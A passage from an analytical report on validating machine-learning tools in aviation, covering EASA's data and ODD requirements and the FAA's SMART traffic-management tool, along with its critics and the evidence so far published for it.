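The concept paper also uses the ODD as "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". This saves effort, but a condition missing from the ODD is then likely to be missing from the data and the tests as well. Objective DM-08 requires a check of whether the ODD itself is appropriate, but if the developers use data they collected to fit the ODD, the two will probably agree even when a condition is missing.

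The data requirements for the MLEAP recogniser cover noise, place names, accents and speech rate. After smoke or a loss of cabin pressure, pilots speak through a microphone inside an oxygen mask, with loud breathing between words. Unless someone had counted masks as a type of noise, a dataset with no such calls would pass a completeness check. It would also pass a representativeness check, because these calls are extremely rare. Robustness tests might not help either. Belkacem and colleagues found that most robustness properties can be verified only close to particular inputs, and speech through a mask is not a small variation on ordinary speech.

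The safety assessment is more likely to find this gap because it starts from harm instead of data. If analysts ask controllers when a wrong transcript would be most dangerous, someone is likely to mention emergencies, and a pilot taking part may then mention masks. The tool could also check whether each input resembles its training data and leave the flight label empty if it does not.

Developers can also search for unlisted conditions in the model's errors. Belkacem and colleagues treat the trained model as a second source of information about the data, alongside the ODD. For example, the 15-second errors from an unrecorded closed exit look like random scatter over a year of landings, but averaging the errors for each day could reveal them. If the closure affects half of a day's landings, that day's average shifts by 7.5 seconds. With 550 landings a day and a standard deviation of 8 seconds,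 chance alone would move the average by only about 0.3 seconds. Weather adds some variation, but the days of the repair work would still stand out, and the developers could then look up what happened on them.

Grouping errors by day, controller team or airline can reveal a problem even if nobody suspected its cause, as long as the hidden condition varies between the groups. COAST's coverage functions apply the same idea to features that experts have selected. EASA could ask applicants to include some groupings that are not part of the ODD, which would take little extra work because the data usually include the date and flight number.

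A bias in the labels is harder to expose. Grouping the runway tool's errors by hour shows no bias at rush hour, because the predicted and recorded times are both 50 seconds. Monitoring reveals the problem only after the tool has changed how controllers work. If they stop hurrying crews and the times return to 60 seconds, the average error reaches the three-standard-error limit after about six landings, but those landings take place with real aircraft behind them. A trial without prompts before installation would produce the same evidence with wider gaps between aircraft.

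Monitoring works in that case because surveillance measures the true time on the runway, whatever the tool predicted. There is no such measurement for NASA's runway configuration tool, so a monitor that counts how often the tool agrees with controllers would not reveal whether both tend to switch runways too late. The provider would have to monitor taxi times, delays and go-arounds instead, and compare them with what an earlier change would have achieved.

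## The FAA's SMART tool for traffic managers

The FAA began using an AI-supported planning tool on 21 September 2026, while EASA was still drafting its rules. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), forecasts where traffic will be too heavy for an airport or sector and recommends routes and departure times that avoid the congestion. The FAA first used it around three Washington-area airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). On 10 November it extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route control centres, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026).

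SMART's developer is Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company that also makes software for airline dispatchers, who plan each flight and its route. The Air Current reported that ASI competed with Palantir and Thales for the work. The reported cost of $875 million is for a 12-year contract that covers SMART and a second product. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) explains that the second product is Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which replaces the decades-old system that the FAA uses to balance demand against capacity. SMART is an addition to FMDS and will use its data. FMDS is still in development, and the FAA is meanwhile testing SMART with airlines, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. If SMART's data sources change when FMDS is ready, the FAA will have to repeat some of these tests.

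SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, put the number at over 200 and also listed turbulence, winds and runway closures. The quality of the forecasts depends more on which past traffic the models learned from, and how many severe storms it included, than on the number of streams. Neither the FAA nor ASI appears to have published this information about the training data.

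### Users and intended uses

According to Ryan, FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

Officials have described the tool's purpose differently at different times:

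- In June, the Department of Transportation said SMART would coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure, as part of a system that can plan months ahead.
- At the launch in September, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said it was making "subtle trajectory changes" and advising the Command Center on weather, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.
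- In October, the plan was to start by rescheduling flights that airlines had cancelled because of bad weather, according to Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.
- In December, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they file.

These tasks may all be part of one programme, but each needs different evidence. Planning a schedule weeks ahead depends on typical weather and demand, while choosing a route for the next two hours depends on where a particular storm is going.

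The FAA also says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts". Bedford speaks of "scheduling conflicts" that become delays, so the term seems to mean that too many flights need the same runway or airspace at the same time, which differs from its meaning in conflict detection.

### An overloaded sector in a storm

The FAA and ASI's central claim is that SMART advises traffic managers and does not separate aircraft. If so, a wrong forecast cannot by itself put two aircraft on a collision course, and SMART needs less demanding evidence than COAST, which displays a minimum that controllers cannot check. But SMART's errors may still do harm. In the FAA's severity examples, a service that misses or misplaces bad weather can have a major effect, and weather advice was among SMART's first uses.

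This example of indirect harm is invented, and no such event appears in the published accounts. In clear weather, a controller team can handle 12 aircraft in its sector at once. Each takes 15 minutes to cross, so the sector's capacity is 48 flights an hour. A solid line of storms then forces aircraft to fly around it. Crossing takes 20 minutes, and the team can handle only 10 aircraft at once because each needs more instructions. Capacity falls to 30 flights an hour.

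Most storms in the records were scattered and left gaps for aircraft to fly through, so capacity was 45. If four out of five stormy days were like this, the average is

$$\frac{4 \times 45 + 1 \times 30}{5} = 42$$

A model that does not distinguish the two kinds of storm predicts 42 for both. Its average error is zero, but it overestimates capacity by 12 flights an hour on the days when the sector can take the fewest. If traffic managers then plan 42 flights an hour, the number in the sector at once rises to

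$$42 \times \tfrac{20}{60} = 14$$

which is four more than the controllers can handle. They have less time to listen to readbacks and to notice that two aircraft are converging.

If they cope, the records will show that the sector handled 42 flights in an hour during a storm. A developer who uses flights handled as the label for capacity would count this hour as a correct forecast, and retraining would reinforce the error. SMART may well distinguish between kinds of storm, but the FAA has not published results showing that it does.

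Several protections stand between the forecast and an accident:

- The specialists, the Command Center and the local managers can each reject a recommendation.
- SMART updates its forecasts during the day, so traffic managers can hold later flights on the ground.
- Controllers can put aircraft in holding patterns or ask neighbouring sectors to slow the traffic.
- A supervisor can split the sector between two teams.
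- Pilots can see storms on their own radar, and conflict alerts and on-board collision avoidance systems remain as the last barriers.

An accident would therefore require several failures, and delays and overworked controllers are much more likely. But the protections are not fully independent, because the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers may all rely on the same forecast. Splitting a sector also takes spare staff, and WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA is thousands of certified controllers short.

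Traffic managers can also misjudge storms without SMART. Bedford told the subcommittee that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert when a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said SMART's predictions could have helped planners find other routes. The FAA could test this by running SMART on the data available that day, but MeriTalk does not report such a test.

### The case for the tool

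The Department of Transportation argues that the present system reacts to congestion instead of predicting it. Weather and airport capacity data are in separate systems, so staff must use many screens and spreadsheets. Buckendorf says traffic managers use software from the 1980s and often get better predictions from the map apps on their phones. He compares SMART to a chess aid that shows them four or five moves ahead but leaves the decision to them, and he told KUNR that it "is not about automating air traffic control."

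If SMART predicts storms and demand better than the existing tools, fewer sectors will be overloaded, and controllers will be less busy and work more safely. FedScoop reported that the tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. However, the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a public fact sheet, says it helps controllers keep aircraft apart. If forecasts affect separation through controllers' workload, bad ones can make it harder to keep aircraft apart.

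The fact sheet lists capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft among SMART's benefits. If airlines fill the extra capacity, sectors will operate closer to their limits, and an overestimate that is harmless today could overload them.

Airline executives have praised SMART in public, but some were apparently more cautious in private. Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser, said operators had told the agency it was "going too fast", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, which takes the quotation from Aviation Week.

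### Beyer, the controllers and the union

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said the agency should not use his constituents "as guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". He also said he had been told that controllers had not been consulted on the design or trained to use the tool, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*.

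*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that by 2 October a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries. A week later he still helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking the FAA to pause SMART. In his accompanying statement, quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he said the FAA must show that SMART is safe and reliable through feedback from controllers and independently verified testing. This demand is more useful than his first because it specifies the evidence that would satisfy him.

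Dave Riley, who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years at the FAA, called SMART "a step in the right direction." He played down fears of an AI out of control because controllers will still separate aircraft. That supports the claim that SMART is not a control system, but it doesn't show whether the tool's forecasts are accurate enough. Riley also thinks the FAA exaggerates what passengers will notice, and he doubts that the tool will do much about the shortage of controllers.

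The controllers' union, NATCA, told reporters at the launch that it had not been involved in SMART's design, testing or implementation, and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. This lack of involvement leaves a gap in the evidence even if the tool never gives a controller an instruction, because controllers know how many aircraft they can handle in a particular kind of storm and would have to handle the extra aircraft if a forecast was wrong.

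### Criticisms that fit a forecasting tool

On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART. They warned that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a concern that comes from other kinds of AI. Hallucination usually means that a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, states something invented as fact. The published accounts describe SMART as predictive software that produces forecasts and recommendations, so its typical error would be a plausible but wrong number, such as the 42 flights in the example.

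The concern has some basis, because the FAA has not said which models SMART contains. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists air traffic control communications among SMART's data. If these include radio speech, SMART may depend on a speech recogniser and be affected by its errors.

The Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published the earlier letter, dated 9 October. It cites a news report about a cyber incident involving Anthropic's Mythos model, which has little bearing on a traffic forecaster. A cloud-based platform needs protection against intruders, but so does conventional software.

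Most of the letter's questions are well suited to SMART. The lawmakers asked how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, and what training staff had received. They raised concerns about automation bias among overworked staff. They also asked whether traffic managers and controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records these overrides. Without such records, the FAA could not distinguish a correct forecast from one that staff had corrected.

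The lawmakers also asked whether the Department had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. Federal policy applies that category to "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", and requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. The Department could argue that SMART falls outside the category because it is a planning tool and does not control traffic. The lawmakers asked for a written explanation if the Department had decided that SMART was not high-impact.

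Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered the critics by calling SMART essentially "dumb AI", according to Shepardson. He presumably meant that it does not act on its own. A simple model can still be wrong about a storm, although its developers may find the error more easily.

### Published and unpublished evidence

The table shows what officials had made public by the House hearing on 1 December.

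| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A safety officer works within the project | Safety risk assessment, test results and forecast accuracy |
| Data | About 200 streams, with examples | Training records, their quality and their coverage of rare weather |
| Unusual conditions | Forecasts update as conditions change | Results for severe storms, missing data and outages |
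| Monitoring | A 90-day evaluation, with a few early results | Criteria for success, rejected recommendations and effects on sector loads |
| Staff training | Training continues after the launch | What staff learned before the launch |

The FAA may have more evidence than this. A second letter, dated 24 November, asked for the validation data and cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment on the letter and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned the safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems but named no benchmark.

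The FAA expanded SMART 50 days into the planned 90-day trial. According to Bedford, airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. This is a reasonable motive for a wider trial, but it does not show that the first one had succeeded. In *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, Broderick had described a plan to expand as the FAA validated the process.

The season also limits the evaluation. Ninety days from 21 September end on 20 December, so even the full period would miss the summer thunderstorms and most of the winter snow. Duffy expected travellers to see gradual improvement by the following summer, when conditions will be most difficult for the tool.

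The main published result is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The FAA does not explain what it compared these flights with, how many recommendations staff rejected, or whether the new routes added traffic to busy sectors. AP's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that the FAA's best example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. That route is far from Washington, so the results apparently include flights outside the first trial's area.

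The savings are a sensible measure of efficiency but provide little evidence about safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes contributed to an overload, the 3/*n* rule shows only that fewer than about 1.7% of reroutes would do so, and only under conditions like those of the trial.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation protects controllers' screens from a software crash, but controllers would still have to handle the additional aircraft that result from a wrong forecast. If SMART fails, traffic managers can presumably return to their existing tools, but FMDS is due to replace the most important of these,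 so the FAA will need a new fallback.

### From airline dispatchers to traffic managers

Buckendorf calls ASI's technology "commercially proven". Alaska Airlines and other carriers use the company's airline product, Flyways AI, and KUNR describes SMART as similar to it. Neither KUNR's interview nor the Department's announcement includes results for Flyways. Good results would show that ASI can process live weather and traffic data reliably and that dispatchers find its routes useful. They would be quite relevant to the use Bedford described in December, because in that use, too, airlines choose routes for their own flights.

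They would be much weaker evidence for traffic managers, because the job is different. A dispatcher wants a fast, economical route for one airline's flight, and a poor suggestion wastes that airline's time and fuel. A traffic manager has to consider every airline's flights and the workload of every sector they cross. Suppose a gap between two storms has room for 10 more flights an hour. One airline's software can send four flights through the gap without a problem, but if five airlines do the same, 20 arrive. SMART could prevent this because it covers all the traffic, but it has to predict how airlines and controllers will respond to its advice. A tool that plans for a single airline can mostly ignore those responses, because that airline's flights are a small part of the traffic.

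If a dispatcher files a route into a sector that will be full, the FAA's traffic managers can change it. But when the traffic managers rely on ASI's forecast, nobody at the national level checks their plan with a separate tool. If Flyways and SMART share a weather model, the dispatcher and the traffic manager could make the same mistake about a storm.

Validation for traffic managers would therefore have to measure sector loads as well as time and fuel. The FAA could replay past storms using only the forecasts available at the time, and ask controllers from each sector how many aircraft they could have handled. It could then compare overloads in centres with and without SMART, separately for scattered storms and solid lines. The first 50 days offered a natural comparison between Washington and the rest of the country. Now that all 22 centres have the tool, the FAA would have to withhold SMART's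 recommendations in some centres, or on some days, to make a similar comparison.
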